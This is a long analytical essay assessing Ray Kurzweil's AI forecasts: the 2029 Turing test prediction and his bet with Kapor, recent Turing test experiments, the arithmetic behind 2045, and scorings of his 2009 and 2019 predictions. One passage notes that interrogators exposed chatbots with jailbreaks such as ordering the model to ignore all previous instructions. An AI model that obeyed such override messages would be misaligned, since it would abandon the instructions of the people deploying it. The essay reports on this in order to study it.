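Kurzweil's 2001 forecast described language models well for its time, and its date was only slightly early. He expected machines to learn to understand language before reading everything, but they learned to understand it by reading. He also drew attention to networks with highly detailed models of neurons, but the networks that succeeded kept the simple units and used far more of them.

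Language models even fit part of the genome argument. A program of about 600 lines, nanoGPT, can define and train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The program relies on a large library of existing code, but it is still tiny compared with the 124 million weights that training produces. Kurzweil was right that a compact design can acquire most of its complexity by learning, though engineers found this design by trial and error rather than taking it from the brain.

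## The 2029 forecast and the Turing test bet

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that AI will reach human level in 2029. He has kept the date but described the event in several ways, from a computer that passes the Turing test to one that matches an expert in every field. The difference matters now because language models have passed some versions of the test but still can't do many things people do.

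### How the forecast changed

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test sometime between 2020 and 2070. He narrowed the forecast to 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). By then, he wrote, computers would routinely pass Turing tests that seemed valid, but people would still argue about whether machines equalled human intelligence in all its diversity. In 2005 he repeated the 2029 date and treated passing the test as proof of human-level intelligence.

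Kurzweil now remembers the 1999 forecast as bolder than it was. In the 2024 interview with Science Friday, he said he had predicted both the Turing test and AGI (artificial general intelligence), "where basically a computer can do anything a human can do." Hardly anyone used the term AGI in 1999, and the book left open whether machines would match people at everything. He also recalled a Stanford conference of about a thousand people, who on average expected it to take a century. He said nobody there thought it would happen within 30 years. But he wasn't alone in expecting it so soon, since Vinge had already predicted greater-than-human intelligence by 2030.

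Kurzweil has defined AGI in at least three ways since then. In June 2024 he emailed Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models who had misread an interview as moving the date to about 2032. In the email, which Marcus (2024) published, Kurzweil defined AGI as AI that can do "any cognitive task an educated human can" and said he still expected it by 2029. He explained that writing as well as the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer.

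He went further in an interview with *The Guardian*, which ZME Science quoted, defining AGI as AI that can do everything any human can do, "but to a superior level". He acknowledged that AI might need a few more years to surpass the best people at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. On a podcast from the network TWiT, he described AGI as matching experts in every field at once, which no human could do.

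Kurzweil hasn't changed the date. "I still predict 2029," he said on another podcast, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, and he thought people might be convinced by 2027 or 2028. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he said 2029 was starting to look conservative. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), published in November, he gave no date but said that putting language and purpose inside a machine had "already been done".

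### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's website for public bets about the distant future. The stake is $20,000, according to *Bet 1* (Kapor, 2002). If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

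Alan Turing left many details of his test open when he proposed it in 1950, so the two men wrote their own rules. Kurzweil's website published them in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002):

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each name one member, and those two choose a third whose views lie somewhere between theirs.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. The foils compete against one computer.
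3. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text message for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The candidates may invent their life stories.
4. Each judge decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, then ranks all four from least to most human.

To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank (the middle of the three it receives) must also equal or beat the median ranks of at least two foils.

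A computer that nobody could tell from a person might still fail. If each judge guessed at random which candidate was the machine and ranked all four at random, the computer would fool at least two judges about 84% of the time but pass the ranking test only somewhat more than half the time. The rules require at least three such trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer has to pass, so if the results are mixed, the committee's decision on that number could settle the bet.

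The bet is still open in December 2026, and apparently nobody has held a session under its rules. Kurzweil could call one before 2029, but whoever calls an early session has to pay for it. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the bet's test in time, according to *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020).

### Whether books are enough

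In his published case for the bet, Kurzweil argued that the hardware would be powerful enough by the 2020s, that brain research would supply the software, and that the machine could then educate itself by reading. Kapor disputed the last two steps in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), also published on Kurzweil's website. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, since these depend on remembering facts, but he thought passing as a person would take much more.

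Kapor pointed out that people have bodies, so they know how things look, smell and feel, and that their emotions shape what they can think. They learn mainly from experience, and most of what they learn is tacit, meaning they never put it into words and often couldn't. A machine that had scanned a whole library would therefore lack this knowledge, and a smart judge could expose the machine by asking about experiences people share. Kapor also doubted that information processing accounts for everything the brain does. He noted, for example, how little anyone knew about how the brain interacts with the hormones that regulate emotion.

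Kurzweil replied that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual, and agreed that emotion was central. He thought engineers would learn how emotion works by studying the brain. Language models have no bodies, and little of their design comes from brain research. They are a good test of Kapor's argument because they learned mostly from text, a method he thought would fail.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

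Kurzweil warned in 2005 that people would claim too early that a machine had passed the Turing test, and that knowledgeable observers, "probably including myself", would debunk the claims. He did so in 2014, when the organisers of a London contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed* recounts his objection that the bot posed as a 13-year-old writing in a second language, which excused its mistakes. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he also published a transcript of his own chat with it.

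In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, made a stronger claim. They released their first results that spring and the final version, with a longer test, a year later. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes experiments in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with two "witnesses" at once, on a split screen. One witness is a person and the other is a machine, and both try to seem human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator has to choose the human.

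The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, which typically lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

Jones and Bergen gave the models two kinds of prompt. In the basic prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and they included the game's instructions and some recent news. The "persona" prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. As a check on the interrogators, they also included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

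The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. A machine that seemed exactly as human as the real witnesses would score 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
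| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the people it competed against, and Meta's LLaMa seemed human about as often as its human competitors. With only the basic prompt, neither model could reliably fool the students, and GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so sarcastic or rude.

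Bergen suggested in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so on their own. Jones and Bergen still count the result as a pass, because every AI system needs some instruction. That is reasonable for the bet too, since its rules don't stop Kurzweil's side from telling the computer how to behave.

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and games of exactly 15 minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMa had scored 65% with Prolific participants in the five-minute games. The drop is small enough to be chance, but it is also consistent with extra time helping interrogators a little.

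Kurzweil's forecast came true four years early if passing means fooling ordinary people in a short conversation. Marcus objected in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that a machine able to fool many people some of the time might not fool a trained judge.

The experiments weaken Kapor's argument. Interrogators asked about opinions, emotions and experiences in half of the games, roughly as he had recommended, but questions about human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen explain that people have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, so a model can imitate such answers. People may never have put most of their knowledge into words, but they have evidently written down enough for a model to sustain a short conversation.

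### A longer test in Finland

A Finnish experiment in May 2026 gave judges more time, with games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes. Each judge typed questions and saw two answers side by side, one from another participant and one from ChatGPT 5.2. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language.

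At the end, 17 of the 36 judges correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. With so few games, the judges' true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about a third to about two thirds, so this result doesn't prove that they were guessing.

Segersven and Henttonen had ChatGPT write its own persona prompt by describing the experiment to it and asking for instructions that would make a model credible. It proposed playing a young Finn who hesitates, forgets details and avoids balanced arguments. This suggests that Bergen's point about the earlier models no longer holds, or at least holds less strongly.

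Sixteen judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. They relied on it in 23 rounds and were right in only two, because the machine was usually the one writing colloquially. Judges who looked for evidence of a body or of sensing the physical world did no better than chance. However, an earlier Finnish study, a 2025 test among rock climbers, gives Kapor some support. Its language model got the facts and the slang right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

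The Finnish games lasted a long time, but judges asked only about five questions on average while also answering another judge's questions. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games had a median of 22 messages in each conversation. In the bet, a judge questions one candidate for two hours, which allows far more questioning than either experiment did. A judge has enough time to check a life story for contradictions, or to teach the candidate a new game and see how it learns.

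The bet's judges could also be much better at identifying machines than the judges in the published experiments. Jones and Bergen's most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or used "jailbreaks", messages such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. In Finland, probing for the known weaknesses of language models worked better than any other method, though the advantage was small and might have been luck. A committee that includes Kapor or his representative would presumably want judges who know these tricks. Jones and Bergen recommend testing expert judges and running games of an hour or more. Kurzweil looks likely to win the bet, given how quickly models have improved and the three years that remain, but the published experiments don't show that a machine could pass the bet's test today.

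### Matching people at everything else

Turing expected interrogators to ask about chess, arithmetic and poetry. Only 12% of Jones and Bergen's games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. To pass, a model now has to hide much of its knowledge. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research centre at Cambridge, notes that AI researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes replacing it with a "Turing-AGI Test" that would give the machine real work to do over several days.

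Kurzweil's 2024 definition, which covers any cognitive task an educated human can do, therefore needs different evidence. The evaluation group METR measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, that AI models can complete half the time. Length here means the time skilled people take to do the same tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would double about ten more times by the end of 2029 and exceed ten years of full-time work. Such a long extrapolation deserves the same suspicion as Kurzweil's price curve, but even a much slower trend would take models well beyond tasks that last a few days.

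In mathematics, AI has gone far beyond the ordinary educated person. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and in November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Kurzweil had expected some of the highest human skills to take longest, but AI reached the top of mathematics while it still lacked some much more ordinary abilities. For example, it can't yet pick up and beat an arbitrary video game on sale. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects it to be able to do so in 2027 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

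On this definition the forecast looks on course, but "an educated human" could mean a typical graduate or the best specialist in any subject. If it means the specialist, Kurzweil is much more optimistic than most forecasters. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) chose 2047.

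This milestone is much broader than a Turing test and stricter than matching a typical graduate, so a panellist could accept those dates and still expect Kurzweil to win the bet. But it is close to his "expert in every field", and his date for that differs from the panel's by about twenty years. The institute polled the panel in April and May, before the autumn's mathematical results, so some members might give earlier dates now. However, proving theorems is only one occupation, and the milestone requires AI to do well in all of them.

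Other forecasters are closer to Kurzweil. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will become more competent than any human expert before 2029, through an "intelligence explosion" in which AI speeds up its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence as early as 2027, by Patel's account. These estimates make it a serious possibility that AI will be an expert in every field by the end of 2029, but the panel's dates are a good reason to think it less likely than not.

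The version in *The Guardian*, that AI will do everything any human can, is the most doubtful because it includes physical work. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027, but gives 2040 as the median date for full automation. Plumbers and nurses do far harder work with their hands than folding laundry, in places not set up for robots, and humanoids are still far from matching them.

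## The 2045 forecast

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He got the later date from a separate calculation, which compares the computing power the world produces in a year with that of all living human brains. The calculation depends on the trend in the price of computing, a guess about how much people will spend on computers, and his choice of how much computing it would take to transform human life.

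### The arithmetic

AI Impacts pieced the argument together from several pages of the 2005 book. With the multiplication written out, it goes like this:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ operations per second.
2. By 2030 the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing, ten times as much as in 2005. That is a billion purchases of $1,000.
3. Each year's new machines will therefore add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ operations per second.
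4. All human brains together do about the same, because 10¹⁰ people × 10¹⁶ operations per second = 10²⁶.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ operations per second. A trillion dollars will then buy 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil wrote that this would bring "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", and he therefore dated the singularity to 2045.

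In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 of computing would match the whole human race in 2049, about four years after 2045. His estimate of the brain's computing power was twice as high then, but that accounts for less than a year of the difference. The 2001 formula gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations per second for 2045, a fortieth of what the 2005 calculation requires. But the 2005 figure for the early 2030s is lower than the formula's, so Kurzweil had become more cautious about the next 25 years and more optimistic about the 15 after that.

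The last step, from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ operations per second, is the weak one. It takes 30 doublings, and Kurzweil allowed about 13 years for them, or one every five months. But in the same questions and answers, he said that information technologies were doubling in power about every year, or a billionfold in thirty years. At that rate, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ operations per second until the early 2060s.

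Kurzweil expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he predicted a millionfold improvement within 20 years and a billionfold one in 25. The last thousandfold improvement would therefore take five years, with a doubling every six months. He also thought specialised chips and idle computers on the Internet might raise the early-2030s figure to 10²⁰, but the remaining 20 doublings would still have to come every eight months. The 2045 date therefore depends on double-exponential growth, and price data since 2005 show no sign of it.

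### Why a billion?

AI Impacts found no explanation in the argument for why the threshold is a billionfold rather than parity. Kurzweil's reason was that the events of the early 2030s would not expand human intelligence profoundly enough. But he also argued that machines with the same capacity as human brains would already be more powerful than people. If so, each year of the early 2030s would add more than the equivalent of all human intelligence, and it is hard to see why that wouldn't be disruptive. AI Impacts allowed that a billionfold might make sense as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should have happened.

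The choice of threshold made little difference at the rate of growth Kurzweil assumed. A threshold of a million would have given a date of about 2041, and a trillion about 2049. With a doubling every year, each extra factor of a thousand adds ten years, and with a doubling every two and a half years it adds 25.

AI Impacts also objected that Kurzweil counted the computing added each year, although he wanted to compare the total in use. If the computing added doubles every year, the total is at most twice the yearly figure, because all earlier years together add no more than the current one. If it doubles every two and a half years and machines last five years, the total is about three times the yearly figure. The problem is minor, since either correction makes the date only slightly earlier.

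Kurzweil thought machines would get more out of the same amount of computing than people would, for several reasons. In the 2001 essay, he cited the ease of copying skills between machines, their perfect memory for facts, and their speed, which could be millions of times that of neurons. In the 2005 book, he added that machines can always run at peak capacity, while people mostly don't.

Language models have some of these advantages, since a model trained once serves millions of users. But as AI Impacts noted, having some advantages doesn't make a machine better overall. For example, a model may contain more information than any person and still fail at something most children can do.

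A larger problem is that operations per second don't measure intelligence. At Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ per brain, 10³⁵ operations per second could run ten billion billion copies of one human mind, but the copies might mostly have the same ideas. In computer chess, each doubling of speed has typically added 50 to 70 rating points, so a machine a thousand times as fast gains several hundred points but is far from a thousand times as good. Better software can matter more than speed. Pocket Fritz played at grandmaster strength with a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's search speed. Kurzweil's factor of a billion is a forecast about hardware, and he gave no rule for converting it into intelligence.

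### The date recalculated from 2026 hardware

In late 2026, $1,000 in 2000 dollars buys roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. This is a generous round number, somewhat above what the average AI chip delivers on 8-bit numbers. Reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 would take 36.5 doublings, so price-performance would have to double about every six months.

The table shows when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ operations per second at slower rates of improvement. The last column gives the year in which the world's new machines would add 10³⁵ operations per second if spending also grew. It assumes spending of $1 trillion in 2026, doubling every seven and a half years, the pace Kurzweil expected between 2005 and 2030.

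| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Constant spending | Growing spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2063 | 2059 |
| 16 months | Kurzweil, 2024 | 2075 | 2068 |
| 1.7 years | Epoch AI, AI chips, 2023–2025 | 2089 | 2077 |
| 2.5 years | Epoch AI, GPUs in general | 2118 | 2095 |

The second rate comes from *The Singularity is Nearer*, where Kurzweil writes that price-performance now doubles about every sixteen months and that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. These two figures are consistent with each other, but they imply that the billionfold threshold will be reached thirty years after the date he still gives.

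More spending brings the date forward most when chips improve slowly, but spending can't grow forever. In the last row of the table, the world would be spending about $560 trillion a year on computers by 2095, several times the size of today's economy. It is easier to imagine a one-off jump. If spending rose tenfold to $10 trillion and stayed there, the date would come 3.3 doublings sooner, or about three years at the fastest rate in the table and eight at the slowest.

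Kurzweil also writes in the 2024 book that "we have kept on schedule", and he is nearly right about the early part of the calculation. At a doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ operations per second in about 2035, only a few years late. At the slowest rate in the table, it will do so in 2043. The forecast would still look reasonable if he had chosen parity with all human brains as his threshold. It goes wrong in the second stage, where he needed another factor of a billion within about 13 years.

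Another difficulty is that Kurzweil's calculation includes the price of the machines but not the electricity to run them. An efficient AI chip now does about 4 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule. At that efficiency, 10³⁵ operations per second would need more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Chips will improve, but erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is a physical limit for ordinary computers. Even at this limit, if each operation erased one bit, 10³⁵ operations per second would use about 300 terawatts, some 15 times the world's current total energy use.

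Kurzweil knew about this limit in 2005 and expected engineers to get around it with reversible computing, in which circuits keep their intermediate results instead of erasing them. Only small experimental circuits of this kind exist. When Science Friday asked him in 2024 about AI's energy use, he said that solar and wind power were doubling every four years and that the Earth receives 10,000 times more sunlight than people need. At that pace, solar and wind would supply roughly as much energy by 2045 as the world uses now, but not 15 times as much.

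### Merging with AI

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines by 2045. He told Science Friday that the brain can't get smarter because its size is limited, but that people will be able to connect it wirelessly to computers in the cloud. This would feel like ordinary thinking, except that answers would appear in the mind without anyone typing into a phone. The 2024 book describes this as adding layers of virtual neurons to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and abstract thought.

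Kurzweil expects the connection to come in the 2030s. In a lecture reported in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said that nanobots in the brain would provide it. By 2045, "once we have fully merged with AI", intelligence would expand a millionfold. A review from the Cato Institute adds that people would gain access to their own "source code", so a very advanced AI could redesign itself and them.

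In 2024 Kurzweil put the brain at about 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a mind with a million times that capacity needs 10²⁰. That much hardware is already on sale, for a little under $200 million at 2026 prices. In his book, he mentions a Google cloud system that could do about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 2023, which is 260,000 times his 2024 estimate for one brain. However, nobody can connect a person to such hardware in the way he describes.

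Brain interfaces are at a much earlier stage. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Elon Musk's Neuralink had implanted chips in roughly a dozen people, which let paralysed patients control a computer by thought. Moving a cursor this way is still far from sharing thoughts with a data centre. In September 2026, Kurzweil became an adviser to another company, Subsense, which wants to avoid surgery. Its users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap with magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Subsense is still experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up.

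Even a perfect connection between brain and computer might not multiply a person's intelligence. Kurzweil points out that neurons work at several hundred cycles a second and electronics at several billion. If every thought had to pass through the biological brain, the brain would slow the whole system. If most thoughts bypassed the brain, the machine would do most of the thinking by itself, and the result might be closer to a person with a very good assistant than to a single, more intelligent mind.

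The philosopher Susan Schneider argues in Fortune that even if chips could take over the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness, after too many changes the person who remains "may not even be you". People might end their lives this way without knowing it. In the same feature, Kurzweil says that expanding how we think is what makes us human. That may be true of the species, but Schneider is asking whether a particular person survives. Her objection doesn't affect whether the technology will exist by 2045, but it does bear on Kurzweil's promise that "we" will be the ones who become more intelligent.

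### From a billion to a million

Kurzweil's forecast of the size of the change has varied more than his date. He still forecast a billionfold expansion by 2045 in IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011). In the 2024 book, he says that the machine part of people's minds will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part when the connection arrives in the 2030s, and that minds will grow "many millions-fold" by 2045. That summer he spoke to *The New York Times* about creating something "thousands of times" or "millions of times" more powerful than the brain, as quoted in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI*. He has since settled on a millionfold increase, and a Hungarian news site reported the same figure in September 2026.

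The billion was the ratio of a year's output of computers to all human brains, while the million applies to each person's mind, but the two can be compared per person. A billion times 10¹⁶ operations per second is 10²⁵, and a million times the newer brain estimate of 10¹⁴ is 10²⁰. Kurzweil's singularity therefore now takes a hundred-thousandth of the computing per person that it took in 2005. The difference is nearly 17 doublings, or 22 years at his current rate of one every sixteen months, yet he still gives the same date.

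With the smaller target, the hardware could arrive close to 2045. If the world keeps spending $1 trillion a year, new machines would provide a millionfold expansion for ten billion people in about 2046 with yearly doublings, 2053 with Kurzweil's sixteen-month doublings, and 2076 at the slowest rate in the table. The smaller multiplier is harder to defend than the lower brain estimate, because a million is as arbitrary a threshold as a billion.

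### Why he still says 2045

Kurzweil also redefines the singularity in the 2024 book. In the questions and answers about the 2005 book, he called the merger of people and machines "just the precursor" to the singularity, which would come when machines redesigned themselves too quickly for unenhanced people to follow. In the 2024 book, the singularity is the merger itself and the expansion of intelligence it brings. Progress would still be too fast for today's people to comprehend, but he expects them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

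Kurzweil's date of 2045 seems late partly because it is when he expects people to catch up with AI by merging with machines. He told Science Friday that human-level AI would probably arrive before 2029, but that he was "sticking with" 2045. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he notes that forecasters on Metaculus had at times expected human-level AI as early as 2026, which put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp". According to the publisher's description, AI will vastly outstrip people during the 2030s, which would already be the singularity by Vinge's definition.

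Other forecasters expect much faster change once AI can do AI research, and Kurzweil has made the same argument. In 2001 he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and thinking a thousand times as fast, for whom a year would be like a millennium. This is hard to reconcile with sixteen years of fairly steady progress after 2029. One reason for a delay, according to the science blog The NESS (2024), is that an AI that rewrites its own code is still limited by its hardware and the available training data. Even with very clever designers, new chip factories take years to build.

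If AI speeds up chip research, price-performance could improve faster than any rate in the table, and the billionfold threshold might come much sooner than 2063. But Kurzweil's curve can't show when that will happen, because people did nearly all the research that produced the gains it plots.

The merger could also take longer than the hardware. Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to help design the brain interfaces, and he said in the MIT lecture that simulated trials would replace medical trials on people. If they do, sixteen years might be enough. If regulators still require ten years of data on how a device affects a living brain, a human trial would need to start by about 2035 to finish by 2045.

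## Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019, scored

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in short statements written as if those years had already come. He made well over a hundred for 2009 alone. Scores for the 2009 and 2019 statements range from 7% to 94% correct. The people who scored them mostly agree about what the world was like in those years, but disagree about what Kurzweil's sentences meant, how to divide them into separate claims, and how late a prediction can come true and still count.

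### Kurzweil's own count

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when he had made 108 in the book. He counted 89 of these as entirely correct, 13 as "essentially correct", three as partially correct, two as about ten years off and one as wrong. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, reported the exchange in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010) and calculated that Kurzweil was giving himself a score of at least 94%.

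By October the number of predictions had risen from 108 to 147. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded each one: 115 were correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, the figure his admirers still quote. Both counts covered the same book's predictions for the same year, but dividing the text differently and grading it again lowered his score by eight percentage points, mainly because he now marked 17 claims partially correct instead of three.

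Kurzweil counted a prediction as "essentially correct" if it was likely to come true within the next year or two. He argued that such a short delay still supported him, because his critics had expected these things to take decades or centuries, or never to happen. That is a fair answer to someone who said "never". But few people in 1999 doubted that computers would get smaller and faster, so a forecaster who predicted this could be wrong mainly about the date.

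Kurzweil also complained that critics picked out his failures. One critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest. He was right to object, since a fair score must cover either all the predictions or a random sample of them.

### Rennie and Knapp

Rennie's main complaint was that Kurzweil kept combining statements that were clearly right with others that were only roughly right. For example, Kurzweil predicted in one sentence that by 2009 personal computers would come in many shapes and sizes, which they did, and that they would commonly be embedded in rings, earrings and clothing. He marked the prediction correct, citing evidence that included iPods clipped to sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He got close to a dozen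 by imagining someone sitting at a desk and including the printer in the count.

Rennie also pointed out that a loose enough reading can make a prediction true on the day it is made. In 2005 Kurzweil told a conference that computers would disappear by 2010. If he only meant that smartphones would do much of the work of computers, that had already begun, because BlackBerry and Treo phones had been on sale since 2002.

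In March 2012 Alex Knapp of *Forbes* judged most of the 2009 predictions wrong. The New Atlantis quotes his verdict on the claim that advances in computing would bring continued economic expansion: "Wrong in every way." That goes a little too far, because although the United States was in a deep recession in 2009, its economy was still about a fifth larger than in 1999.

Robertson's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were 'unarguably accurate,' he says*, a news report for The Verge, covers Kurzweil's reply. Kurzweil cited a detailed study that had found his predictions highly accurate. The New Atlantis credited him with a few good points but noted that he didn't mention having written the study himself.

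### The volunteer scorings

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted 63 passages in the 2009 chapter and chose ten at random to avoid picking favourites. He gave the predictions until the end of 2011 to come true, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of them into a ten-year format, but otherwise judged them as written. He found five passages at least partly true and four at least partly false, and could not classify one.

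Some readers of Armstrong's post on the forum LessWrong, *Kurzweil's predictions* (2012), found this far too generous. One scored the same ten passages at 10–20%, because he required every part of a passage to be basically right. Another gave four out of ten and thought that was generous.

Armstrong then recruited nine volunteers as additional judges. He split the chapter into 172 statements, and the volunteers made 531 ratings on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Each worked through the statements in a different random order. According to the methods post of *Assessing Kurzweil*, he told them to judge each statement on its own, to give no benefit of the doubt for vague wording, and not to mark any down for being trivial. He also told them to consider whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

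The results in the main post of *Assessing Kurzweil* were 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, gave 30% and 57%. These volunteers chose which statements to rate, and their instructions left out the rule about ignoring neighbouring statements. The missing rule may explain part of the gap, since a judge who has just found one half of a passage false may be harsher on the other half.

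Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) maintained this view in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and called Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, which he split into 105 statements. This time 34 volunteers made 3,078 ratings. Only 24% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", while 67% were "false" or "weakly false". "False" ratings alone made up more than half of the total.

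*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay for the twentieth anniversary of Kurzweil's 2005 book, reports this as 24% of the claims being accurate, but the percentages are shares of ratings, not of claims. If each claim's ratings are averaged, only three of the 105 claims are closer to "true" than to "weakly true", while 32 are closer to "false" than to "weakly false". This is a strict test, because a few dissenting ratings can pull an average away from either end of the scale.

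The lowest score comes from a software engineer who in 2022 graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia. The engineer set aside claims that were too vague and judged four of the remaining 59 correct, or 7%. Near misses counted as wrong, and so did any claim with a wrong part. Counting three borderline cases as correct would have raised the score to 11%. The list covers several books and target dates, and it paraphrases Kurzweil instead of quoting him, so the 7% isn't directly comparable with the other scores.

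| Judges | Claims | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong, 2012 | 10 random passages for 2009 | 50% | 40% |
| Nine LessWrong volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Software engineer, 2022 | 59 for various years | 7% | 93% |

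"Right" includes "essentially correct" in Kurzweil's rows and "weakly true" in the volunteers' rows. The remainder is partially correct or undecided.

### The same claims, different verdicts

**The $1,000 computer.** Kurzweil predicted that a personal computer costing $1,000 in 1999 dollars would perform about a trillion calculations per second, according to the book's text as quoted on the blog Rad Geek People's Daily. He marked this correct. In 2009, a $500 graphics card could reach roughly that speed, and the rest of the computer cost about another $500. The software engineer declined to score the claim, because a chip's theoretical peak is a poor measure of a computer's speed and Kurzweil hadn't specified the kind of calculation. An ordinary processor alone managed less than a tenth of a trillion calculations per second. Still, Kurzweil only claimed that such a computer would exist, and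 it did, so it seems fair to count the prediction as correct.

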